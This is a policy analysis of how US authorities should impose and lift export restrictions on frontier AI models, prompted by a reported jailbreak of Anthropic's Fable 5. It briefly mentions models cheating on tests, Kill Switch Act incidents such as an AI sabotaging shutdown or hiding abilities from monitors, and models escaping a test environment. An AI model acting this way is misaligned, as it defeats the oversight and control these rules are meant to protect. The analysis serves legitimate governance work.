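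American law has several levels of proof. The last column below suggests what each might have required in June.

| Level of proof | Meaning | Familiar use | In June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts point to a problem | A brief police stop | A credible report from Amazon |
| Probable cause | There is a fair probability | An arrest or search warrant | Officials repeat the jailbreak themselves |
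| Preponderance of the evidence | More likely than not | Most civil lawsuits | Tests also show that the remaining models probably can't do the same |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Highly probable | Committing someone to a psychiatric hospital | Independent testers repeat the comparison and agree |

The right level depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let q be the chance that a model really meets the legal test for a restriction. W is the cost of restricting it if it doesn't, and D is the cost of leaving it alone if it does. Officials should restrict the model when:

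q × D > (1 − q) × W, which is the same as q > W / (W + D)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a mistaken two-week suspension costs $20 million, because most customers wait for the model to return. Leaving a dangerous model up for those two weeks costs $80 million, because attackers hurry to use a jailbreak before the developer fixes it. Officials should then suspend the model if they are more than 20 percent sure it is dangerous. For a year-long suspension, a mistake might cost $900 million, because customers leave for good, while leaving a dangerous model up might cost $600 million, because the developer probably fixes the fault during the year anyway. Officials would then need to be more than 60 percent sure.

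In government contracting, an agency can suspend a contractor temporarily on "adequate evidence", which courts have compared to probable cause, but it needs a preponderance of the evidence to bar the contractor for years. The same two standards would suit AI models. The government would need adequate evidence for an emergency order and a preponderance for a lasting one. Reasonable suspicion would be enough to make a developer submit a model for testing.

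Requiring clear and convincing evidence has some appeal for lasting orders, since they may take a product away from millions of people. But evaluations of AI models are noisy, and this standard of proof would keep a model on sale even if officials were 70 percent sure that it met every part of the legal test.

Officials should have to prove facts that testers can check, such as that the model passes the capability threshold and that its safeguards fail. If they had to prove that an attack was more likely than not, they could almost never act. A 2 percent chance of a blackout may justify a restriction, but it would not meet that standard.

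### What a written finding should contain

A finding should let another team repeat the tests and let the developer see where it disagrees.

| Item | What officials should record |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact weights, instructions and filters, and the date of the test |
| Access | Whether the safeguards were on, and how much computing the model could use |
| Effort | The testers' expertise and hours, the number of attempts and any hints they gave |
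| Results | Successes and failures on every task |
| Comparison models | Results for named rivals, with the same tasks, budget and hints |
| Safeguards | What the filters blocked, what monitoring caught and what repair the developer offered |
| Uncertainty | The range of likely results, what the tests couldn't measure and any dissent among the testers |

Testers often don't report how much effort they made or how many attempts failed, and readers can't interpret the results without that information. One success in two attempts means something very different from one in 2,000. The think tank IFP also points out that a model's score depends on the software testers build around it, and that testers may have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to learn how it got an answer. A model can pass a test by cheating, which CAISI has discussed on its research blog.

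CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), already publishes comparisons with rival models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found that the Chinese company's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. NIST says the center is also taking public comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone. The final guide could supply a method for the comparison a finding needs.

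The FRONTIER Act would require much less. Under the July draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, the commerce secretary would have to write down the factual basis and main reasons for a final emergency order. The secretary would have to add a technical assessment only if the department had already published methods for one, so if it never published any, no assessment would be required. Congress could close this gap by requiring the department to publish methods.

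### The Atlantic Council's proposal

The Atlantic Council essay divides the work among three agencies. CAISI would examine models, and BIS could restrict a model only on the basis of a written finding from CAISI. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, would contribute data on threats. CAISI has technical staff but cannot restrict a model, while BIS can but is not mainly a testing body.

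One proposal would require the government to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before suspending public access to a model. The commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers of Congress would receive the finding within 48 hours. The order would lapse after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. Published criteria would also set a notice period, because Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply in June.

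This is the most complete public proposal on who should decide, and its best feature is that BIS must rely on a CAISI finding. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the shutdown, but the results had little influence on the decision. Under the proposal, Commerce would have needed a written CAISI finding before acting.

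Two of the conditions need different wording. "Ongoing harm" seems to require victims, so if someone broke GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards tomorrow, the government would have to wait for the first attack before acting. A better condition would be a finding that the model meets the published test for a restriction.

Requiring "new evidence" for renewal could also end a justified order, because a model may be just as dangerous on day 31 as on day one. The FRONTIER Act handles this better. Its final orders last 90 days, and the secretary can renew one by making a new finding on the facts at that time. Repeating the original tests on the current model and its current rivals should be enough for that finding.

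Reporting to Congress within 48 hours is practical because officials would already have written the finding. The bill allows three days but leaves out the intelligence committees, which are best equipped to read a secret annex. Neither plan includes the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees, which normally oversee export controls.

### Sanctions and foreign investment law

The Atlantic Council author wants Congress to borrow written findings and notifications from two existing systems. Both have useful parts, but neither is a complete model.

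To impose sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president must immediately tell Congress what the threat is, what the government will do and why those steps are necessary, and must report again at least every six months. The emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it.

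Renewal is the weak part, because the president only has to give notice that the emergency continues. Presidents have renewed the 1979 emergency over Iran every year for more than four decades. Renewing 30-day AI orders could become just as routine if officials did not have to test the model again.

An interagency committee led by the Treasury reviews foreign investments that might threaten national security. The president can block a deal on "credible evidence" that the foreign buyer might do harm, but only if other laws don't provide an adequate remedy. The committee has 45 days for a review and usually another 45 for an investigation, and the president then has 15 days to decide. This process is too slow for responding to a jailbreak. Its evidence requirement is also low for a decision that can be permanent, since the president needs evidence only that the buyer might do harm.

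Congress could still copy the way the law separates intelligence analysis from policy decisions. The director of national intelligence analyses the threat from each deal but has no vote or policy role on the committee. The law also keeps filings confidential, which makes companies more willing to be frank.

### Licensed private assessors

The FRONTIER Act would add private testers by requiring each very large developer to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the new under secretary of commerce for AI security. The organization would get unredacted records and access to systems and staff, and would report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, at least every six months. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

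Continuous access is a big advantage. An assessor who had worked inside Anthropic for months could have judged the Amazon report much faster than an official seeing Fable 5 for the first time.

The assessor's independence is less certain, because the developer chooses and pays the assessor. The bill requires conflict-of-interest rules, and an assessor can lose its licence if it approves a model that turns out to be inadequately protected. But the assessor would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims rest entirely on tests by companies or by vendors they choose. The British institute's work is an exception, but the objection applies to this bill. The under secretary could make assessors more independent by assigning them to developers and paying them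 from a common fund.

The assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. An export restriction depends on narrower questions, so the assessors' reports would be useful evidence but could not replace a finding on those questions. The secretary could also act without a report. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary but would not need the under secretary's agreement.

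Under the bill, the secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary 30 days to decide. At the hearing the secretary would have to show "adequate evidence", which the bill doesn't define. The bill sets no higher level of proof for the final order.

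The secretary, or a hearing officer the secretary picks, would run the hearing. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. Since a provisional order could last 45 days, Commerce could have repeated the 18-day June restriction without a judge considering the evidence.

### Whether CAISI could do the job

The agency is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the administration's preferred term for AI, but its problems predate the renaming.

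#### Money and staff

Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times CAISI's because it counts a loan that raises CAISI's total this year to about $15 million, and it reports that the British institute has more than three times the staff. The documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several weaknesses found by the British testers and none found by CAISI.

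IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for basic tests and $84 million to do everything the administration has assigned to it. The administration asked for $27 million for 2027, before the recent jump in AI models' hacking ability. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger center with its own high-security computers, which would cost $67 million to $155 million a year plus setup costs.

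These estimates cover far more work than writing findings for export orders. CAISI could probably write a few findings a year with its present staff, since it is widely thought to have some of Washington's best technical people. It would struggle if two laboratories released models in the same week and it had to compare both with every rival model.

#### Leadership and publication

The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director of CAISI in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run the center temporarily. The center still had no permanent head in November.

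In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to the science office and the national cyber director. The following month, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters say this could bring the center more influence and money. Critics fear that officials will alter or mute its results.

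In June, officials told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal. Members of both parties objected, including Republican Senator Ted Budd and Democratic Representative Ro Khanna.

NIST still lists assessments of Chinese models from after the pause, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, although some accounts say that CAISI has stopped publishing altogether. NIST lists no new assessment of an American model. Losing the American assessments is worse than losing the Chinese ones would be, because an American developer facing a restriction would need to see how CAISI had judged its American rivals.

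#### Who controls the finding

The Atlantic Council plan treats CAISI as a check on BIS, but the commerce secretary oversees both. A secretary who wanted to restrict a model could press CAISI for a finding that supports the restriction. Congress could give CAISI's director a fixed term, though a president who wanted to remove the director might challenge the term in court.

A cheaper option is to make the finding harder to fake. The people who ran the tests should sign it, any of them could attach a dissent, and Congress would receive the finding and any dissents. Federally funded research centers could repeat the decisive test, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests for the executive order's classified benchmarks. These centers, which include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE, already have secure facilities and don't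 depend on AI developers for money. But they work under Defense Department contracts, so Anthropic might doubt their independence after its fight with the Pentagon. To address such doubts, the developer could choose the laboratory from a list.

### The NSA's role

The National Security Agency (NSA) has the best case for leading assessments of cyberattack risk because it has classified information. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes CAISI's mandate as covering only unclassified evaluations. An assessment based only on public information might miss that a hostile intelligence service already had everything it needed for an attack except the AI model.

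Under the executive order, however, the NSA's director both sets the classified threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists warns that no outside expert can catch a mistake. The agency may also have an interest in the result. The Center for AI Safety cites a Financial Times report that the NSA uses Anthropic's Mythos model for cyberattacks. An agency that uses a model for attacks has a reason to keep it from everyone else, including defenders who would use it to fix the vulnerabilities the agency exploits.

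The NSA should therefore have the role that the intelligence director has in investment reviews. It would give CAISI a written analysis of the threat and help design realistic tests, but CAISI would sign the finding. Keeping these roles separate has become harder. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* that in November Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was due to take temporary charge of the national cyber director's office. If the October plan went ahead, some CAISI officials would report to an office run by the head of the intelligence community.

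### Evidence from developers, rivals and investors

CAISI depends on developers' cooperation. It has voluntary testing agreements, including some signed in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Atlantic Council paper warns that fear of enforcement could make developers share less. It could also make them stop running the tests most likely to find a problem. The paper argues that the thresholds for review should not depend on what companies volunteer. If every model above a published threshold had to be examined, a developer would gain little by staying silent.

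Congress could also bar penalties based on problems that an AI developer reports promptly. Aviation has a similar protection: pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential programme run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't use those reports to punish them, except for accidents and crimes. Congress should still allow restrictions on the model, because reporting a danger doesn't reduce it. Officials could use the report to decide what to test, then base their finding on their own results.

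Reports from outsiders need similar care. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells access to its models, but it also builds competing ones. It could gain or lose from a restriction on Fable 5, and its motives don't show whether the jailbreak worked. A tip should be enough to start a test, but the government should never issue an order based on a tip alone. The finding should list the informant's financial ties, and CAISI should include the informant's own models in the comparison so that a company has less to gain from reporting a flaw its own products share.

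### Secret evidence

The government can share much of a finding with the developer. To fix the jailbreak, Anthropic had to know how it worked, and sharing results for Fable 5 and its rivals would not expose any spies. The information most worth protecting is who plans to use a model and how the government knows.

The FRONTIER Act would give the developer "all information on which the Secretary relied" for the hearing, with no exception for classified material. An official who feared exposing a source might therefore leave the intelligence out and give a weaker reason instead.

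Under both sanctions and investment law, the government can show classified evidence to a judge in private, without the other side present. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence against its purchase of wind farm projects in Oregon. In 2012 another appeals court held that the Treasury should have reduced the unfairness of using secret evidence against an Islamic charity, for instance by giving the charity a summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the material.

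An AI law could combine these methods. The developer would get the technical results and an unclassified summary of the threat within a day or two. Its cleared lawyer and one cleared engineer could read the rest, and a judge or reviewer with technical staff could question the people who wrote it. The engineer is important because a lawyer may not notice that testers gave a hint to Fable 5 but not to GPT-5.5.

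Secret evidence alone could support an emergency order, but a lasting order should also require technical results that the developer can respond to. This requirement would rarely shield a dangerous model from a lasting order. If intelligence agencies learned that a foreign service had a working jailbreak, CAISI could try to reproduce it during the emergency period and cite its own test results in the finding, without revealing the source of the tip.

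## Limiting the restriction and deciding when it ends

After officials find in writing that a model meets the legal test, they still have to decide what to do. They could give the developer a week to repair a filter or switch the model off worldwide. ECRA's undefined word "necessary" doesn't settle the choice.

A workable rule would require officials to start with the mildest measure and move to a harsher one only if the extra harm it prevents is worth the extra cost. Comparing a restriction only with doing nothing is not enough. In the invented blackout discussed earlier, the model is the attackers' only route, and a $10 million shutdown prevents an expected loss of $20 million. Suppose the developer could instead block the model from writing attack code, which would remove 90 percent of the risk and cost $1 million.

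| Measure | Expected loss prevented | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one function | $18 million | $1 million | $17 million |
| Full shutdown | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million |

The shutdown is better than doing nothing, but it costs $9 million more than the block and provides only $2 million more protection. If the block removed only 40 percent of the risk, its net benefit would fall to $7 million and the shutdown would be the better choice. The decision depends on how well the milder measure works, so the finding should name that measure and give test results showing why it would not be enough.

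### The available measures

| Measure | Risk it fits | Can officials enforce it? | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair deadline | A jailbreak that gives attackers little before the fix | Yes, by repeating the attack on the due date | Almost nobody, unless a hasty filter blocks ordinary work |
| Blocking one function | One dangerous ability, such as writing attack code | Mostly, on a hosted model; not once the weights are public | Defenders everywhere who need that function |
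| Vetting users | An ability too dangerous for the public but useful to known defenders | Yes for hundreds of organisations, hardly for millions of people | Small firms, independent researchers and allied defenders whom officials don't know |
| Limits by country or end user | Use by a named adversary | Well against known customers, poorly against false accounts | Harmless users in the listed countries |
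| Control of weights only | Theft or transfer of the model itself | Yes, until the developer publishes the weights | Foreign engineers who work with the weights, and data centres abroad |
| Suspension for foreign persons | Danger from foreign users whom nobody can tell apart | Only if the developer knows its users' nationality | Foreign staff, allied defenders and often Americans |
| Full shutdown | Severe, immediate danger from any user or from the model itself | Yes, within hours, on a hosted model | Everyone |

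The order is approximate. A control on weights can cause a foreign engineer to lose her job, but it wouldn't affect a customer who only sends prompts. It also doesn't prevent jailbreaks, because the attacker uses the model through prompts and doesn't need a copy.

Limits on specific end users fit the risk Lutnick named in June, use by foreign military intelligence. Some intelligence officers would evade such limits with false accounts, so when officials weigh a limit, they should count only the share of the risk it would remove.

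Vetting fits a model like Mythos 5. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing in early June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) says that American officials worried about partners with close links to China, reportedly a reference to a South Korean telecommunications company. If so, Commerce could have had Anthropic remove that company and let the others keep access.

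Vetting also lets the developer decide who gets access. Reddie (2026) warns in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that companies' commercial incentives may not match the public interest. A developer wants customers and may prefer large ones. Published vetting criteria would help, especially for a customer such as a Warsaw hospital with no contacts in Washington.

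### Why a nationality rule shuts down a mass service

Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, but even a good check might not have kept Fable 5 online. Suppose a service has 10 million users, 6 million of them foreign, and its check wrongly passes 1 percent of the foreigners, or 60,000 people. At the $300,000 maximum civil fine per violation in ECRA's 2019 text, the company's theoretical liability is $18 billion. Commerce would be unlikely to demand nearly that much, but the letter threatened penalties for letting foreigners in and none for keeping Americans out, so a cautious company will block everyone.

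The usual signals don't help much in identifying foreign persons. An internet address gives only a rough location, so it can't distinguish a Canadian in Chicago from an American. A foreign passport doesn't prove that a user is a foreign person, because the export rules exclude green card holders from that category. When another company builds a product on Fable 5, Anthropic may never learn who that product's users are.

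Licences were not a practical way around the restriction. The letter, as quoted by News Times, required an "individually-validated license" before any export, a process better suited to a shipment of machine tools than to millions of chatbot accounts.

Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The company might therefore manage a partial block next time. But people would then have to prove their citizenship to use a chatbot, and a determined spy could still borrow an American's account.

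A better order would name the countries or organisations of concern, require reasonable checks and give the developer a few days to introduce them. If the danger is too urgent for that, officials should order a short suspension for everyone and justify applying it to everyone. They would then have to count the harm to Americans against the order.

Foreign staff need separate treatment because their employer already knows them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.6 Regional stability* is a useful precedent. For certain controlled technologies, it exempts most foreign employees and contractors who already worked for the affected companies on September 6, 2024, and it also covers later versions of the same technology. Similar wording in the June 12 letter would have let Anthropic's foreign engineers help with the repair from the first day.

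### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the rules through CISA, its cybersecurity agency. The bill isn't an export control, so its orders could cover American users openly.

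#### Coverage and triggers

The bill covers AI systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices. The company must offer the system to others, and the company and its affiliates must together have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue requirement leaves out new models. Fable 5, for example, went on sale in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. The department could fix this, because the bill requires it to update both definitions by rule within 90 days and every year after.

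Four kinds of event count as a "covered incident":

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct the developer or operator didn't intend that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from monitoring or shutdown controls
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend

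Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days. The department would also have to consider requiring them to build in graduated responses for when there is evidence of a "credible risk" of an incident. These include slowing the model, restricting one of its abilities, suspending it, and moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. The last of these protects people who depend on the model. Under the draft, the department would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

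The department itself can give orders only after it consults Commerce and the director of national intelligence and determines that an incident "has occurred". It may then order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The bill doesn't specify which incidents warrant throttling, suspension or shutdown, so officials would have to decide each time.

All four events exclude "red-teaming or other structured testing". The exclusion protects honest testing, since a company shouldn't face a shutdown order because its testers found a problem. It would probably also have excluded the Amazon jailbreak. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, began inside an OpenAI test and involved an unreleased model. The department could argue that the test stopped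 being "red-teaming" once the models escaped, because the bill defines that term as testing in a controlled environment. The bill doesn't define "other structured testing", though, and an unreleased model has no outside customers or revenue. Congress should end the exclusion as soon as a model affects a system outside the test, and should also cover unreleased models.

#### Penalties, review and status

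A company could face penalties of up to $2 million a day for violating the Act and up to $20 million a day for violating its emergency provisions. It would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, which would stay in force meanwhile. If the department didn't answer within five days, its silence would count as a decision "in the negative", presumably a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. This improves on export control law, which gives a company almost no way to challenge the reasons for a restriction.

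The bill's weakness is that an order has no expiry date and there is no test for lifting one. A company that fixed its model on day ten would have missed the 48-hour deadline and would have no formal way to ask for the order to be lifted.

Two AI safety groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the bill, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January. If it isn't, he would have to reintroduce it, though from a stronger position, since House Democrats have elected him caucus chair and will control the chamber.

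### Rasser's ladder of remedies

Martijn Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, starts with how serious the problem is and matches a response to it. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes four levels:

| Problem | Response |
|---|---|
| Narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help with misuse | Release on conditions, with narrower access and more logging |
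| High-risk ability behind safeguards that people can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and a required fix |
| Acute national security threat | Emergency order, classified review and escalation to other agencies |

An independent agency would run the system, with CAISI as its technical base. If a threat were credible and acute, the agency would have 72 hours to conduct an emergency review and could then issue a temporary order. It would have to complete independent validation and issue a written determination within 30 days. The government would carry the burden of proof throughout, and an order would lapse if officials missed a deadline.

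Seventy-two hours seems very short when developers test their own models for months. Rasser replies that the agency would be checking one reported exploit against results it already had from a standard 30-day pre-release review. That is convincing for a jailbreak of a model the agency has examined, but less convincing for a model it has never seen or a new kind of behaviour that the earlier tests didn't measure.

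The ladder would have given officials other options in June besides shutting two models down or ignoring the report. But "moderate" and "high-risk" need definitions, or officials could put any jailbreak on whichever level they liked. The top level is also mostly a list of procedures, with no rule for deciding whether to cut off one country or the whole world, so officials would still need to compare the effect of each measure with the harm it would do.

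### Publishing an interim control for every developer

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can already control a new technology temporarily without singling out a company. Its *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2012) created the 0Y521 holding category for unlisted items, which Mayer Brown suggested using for AI models. To add an item, Commerce needs the agreement of the Defense and State Departments and must determine either that the item gives the United States at least "a significant military or intelligence advantage" or that foreign policy reasons justify a control.

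The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then publishes a description in the Federal Register. *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, which lists the items, allows a description that isn't specific to one company. For example, an entry could cover the weights of any model that takes over a specified test network in at least half of its attempts.

In January 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set a precedent in AI by using the category for software designed to automate the analysis of satellite and other geospatial images. Its *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) extended that control a second time, for a total of three years.

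An entry expires after one year unless BIS moves the item to a permanent category or extends the entry. BIS can extend an entry twice, by one year each time, if the government has proposed a control to the relevant international export control group. After that, the head of BIS can keep extending it on national security or foreign policy grounds. BIS must publish every extension.

The test for adding an item is better than "unacceptable risk" because it implies a comparison with rivals abroad. An ability that foreign models also have can hardly give the United States a significant advantage. But foreign policy reasons alone are also enough to add an item, and BIS refused a request in 2012 to delete that ground. The rule also excludes these classifications from BIS's ordinary appeals process.

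A year is a long time for AI, since open models may catch up sooner. The category is also broad. It requires a licence for every country except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, although BIS reviews applications case by case and can write exceptions for a particular item. An entry wouldn't settle whether remote use is an export, so for now the category is safest to use for model weights. A sensible law would let a letter to one company last only a few weeks, after which Commerce would have to publish an entry covering every comparable model or let the restriction lapse.

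### What the June letters asked for

The two letters that ended the June controls show what officials wanted before lifting them. Lutnick's June 26 letter cited "significant progress" and let listed organisations use Mythos 5 again. Semafor counted more than 100 American institutions on the list. The exemption covered their foreign employees, so a French engineer at an approved American company could use the model, but defenders at a French company still had to wait. The remaining requirements stayed "in effect until further notice", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

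The June 30 letter withdrew the controls and recorded three commitments. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, lists them. Anthropic announced further commitments the same day. Some of them address the stated risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and others have little to do with it.

| Condition or commitment | Where it appears | Connection to diversion of these two models |
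|---|---|---|
| Only listed organisations may use Mythos 5 | June 26 letter | Direct, because it limits who has access |
| A new classifier against the reported jailbreak | Anthropic's announcement | Direct, because a spy with an account gets less help |
| Detect and address security risks | June 30 letter | Direct, but with no measure of success |
| Tell the government about malicious activity | June 30 letter | Partial, because it helps officials notice diversion after it starts |
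| Work on protocols and standards for releases | Both letters | Weak, because much of it concerns future models |
| Early government access to future models, and staff and computing power for joint research | Anthropic's announcement | None |

The general commitments may be good policy, because officials who test the next model before its release are more likely to find a serious flaw in time. But Fable 5 shouldn't stay offline just because its developer hasn't yet agreed to share a different model.

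In the June 30 letter, Commerce kept the right to reconsider the controls "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments." Officials could therefore cite a dispute with Anthropic over the release of a later model as a reason to restrict Fable 5 again, even if Fable 5 were no more dangerous than before. Spencer Fane notes that the letter has no criteria for reimposing the controls and does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

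In an X post quoted by Fox Business, Lutnick also wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The controls had applied to exports, but he described something closer to product approval.

### How a missing exit test becomes leverage

Officials told Anthropic that the restrictions would end once it had met their security concerns, according to Wingrove and Metz, but it was unclear what steps that required. At the same time, the company was negotiating a policy framework for future cases. A developer in that position can't tell which requests it has to accept to get the restrictions lifted.

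Suppose a shutdown costs a developer $5 million a day and the developer expects the order to last another 60 days. It would gain by accepting any demand that cost less than $300 million if doing so ended the order at once, whether or not the demand made the model safer. If the law instead guaranteed release after a $10 million repair that took a day, the developer would have little reason to pay much more than that for a deal. The government would still get the repair, but it would lose most of its leverage to obtain other concessions.

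This doesn't prove that Commerce extracted anything from Anthropic. The company had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, and it describes its undertakings as a mix of existing work and new proposals. It also favours mandatory testing, so it might have offered most of these undertakings without a shutdown. But a developer with different views would have had the same incentive to agree.

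In their August letter, Senator Gillibrand and four colleagues asked what legal authority officials rely on when they request changes to a model and present an export control as the alternative, and how officials record such requests. A good response would be to put general commitments in a separate agreement with its own remedies, so that breaking a commitment couldn't bring back a restriction on an unrelated model.

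### Criteria for lifting a control

Officials shouldn't be able to keep a restriction that they couldn't lawfully impose today. The criteria for lifting a control should therefore mirror those for imposing it.

| Officials may impose a control only if | They must lift or reduce it when |
|---|---|
| The model reaches the published capability threshold | A new test shows that the version on offer no longer reaches it |
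| Attackers couldn't do as much with the tools that restrictions on matching American models would leave them | The remaining tools now give attackers the same ability |
| The safeguards don't keep attackers from using the ability | The known bypass and close variants no longer unlock it |
| No milder measure is enough | A milder measure would now be enough, and they can switch to it |

Any one of these changes should be enough to end the restriction. A developer that repairs its safeguards shouldn't also have to wait for foreign rivals to catch up.

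The safeguards test can't require perfection. Reddie argues that no developer can build a frontier model that nobody can misuse, and a rule that requires one would keep every restricted model offline forever. But a high success rate can make safeguards look stronger than they are, because even a filter that blocks 99 percent of attempts can fail against an attacker who keeps trying. Anthropic says that what gets past its new classifier isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and that claim matters more than the share of attempts the classifier blocks. Testers should check it by measuring the hardest task they can complete after a determined effort.

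Retests also need a limit. If a faulty repair has a 10 percent chance of passing by luck, a developer that takes the test five times has a 41 percent chance of passing at least once. CAISI could require a real change to the model or its filters before each new test, and count earlier results when the change is small.

The developer should be able to request a retest at any time, and CAISI should have to finish it within, say, five working days. Rasser's rule that orders lapse after a missed deadline would keep officials from prolonging a restriction by doing nothing. Because CAISI is short-staffed, a judge could grant one brief extension if the model still appeared dangerous.

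Officials should need a new finding that meets the original test before they restrict the model again. "Changed circumstances" could then include a new jailbreak or a jump in the model's abilities, but not a quarrel with its developer. Commerce should also publish its reasons for lifting a control, except for details that would help an attacker, so that developers whose models have similar flaws know what kind of repair was enough.

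## A draft standard applied to real cases

The tests for imposing and lifting a control fit into a short clause. The example below is not text from a bill. Bold type marks the words that leave officials the most discretion.

> 1. The Secretary of Commerce may restrict the export, release or remote use of a covered model only after finding in writing that:
>
> (a) in tests, the model **reliably** completes a task on the public list of dangerous tasks;
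>
> (b) attackers would be **materially** less able to complete that task if the Secretary restricted this model and every American model that matches it;
>
> (c) a **determined** attacker with the kind of access that the restriction would remove could get past the model's safeguards; and
>
> (d) the extra harm that the restriction would prevent, compared with any milder measure, **justifies** its extra burden.
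>
> 2. A restriction may last up to 14 days if there is adequate evidence of these facts, and longer only if they are more likely than not to be true.
>
> 3. The Secretary must lift or reduce the restriction within five working days after a test shows that any of these facts is no longer true.
>
> 4. An official's request to a developer counts as a restriction if the official presents a restriction as the alternative.
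>
> 5. A covered model is one whose training used more than the published amount of computing power, or one that scores about as well as such models on the public screening test.

Commerce could define "reliably" numerically by public rule, such as five successes in ten attempts on a stated budget. It could define "determined" with a dollar limit. "Materially" is harder to define, because officials have to predict what attackers would do without the model. A rule could presume a material difference if the best alternative tool succeeds less than half as often as the model or costs ten times as much.

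Applying the word "justifies" will still require judgement, because no test can settle how to weigh a possible blackout against the certain loss of a product. A court could at least check that officials had estimated both.

The table applies the clause to four cases, using only public facts.

| Case | Dangerous ability | Added risk | Safeguards fail | Milder measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
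| Fable 5, June 12 | Likely with filters off | Not shown | Only on minor tasks, as far as anyone has shown | A repair | A test, but no restriction |
| GPT-5.6, late June | Depends on the level Congress chooses | Unknown | Not shown | A limited preview | No order |
| Kimi K3, after publication | Unknown | Almost none that the US can remove | Yes | None that would work | No restriction |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December | Yes | Probable | Unknown | Limits on cyber functions | A test of the public version; a control on weights is possible now |

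### Fable 5 on June 12

Fable 5 was one of the strongest models on sale, so the clause would almost certainly have covered it. Its underlying model, Mythos 5, probably had a dangerous ability too, since Anthropic had kept it from the public for that reason.

The public evidence on added risk favours Anthropic, whose tests found that older models could write the same exploit code. But outsiders don't know how much the Amazon jailbreak could unlock on harder tasks. The June 18 letter that the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published asked Commerce for the results of any evaluation of all models against one standard. Those results would probably decide the case, and the letter's signers offered to hear them in a classified session.

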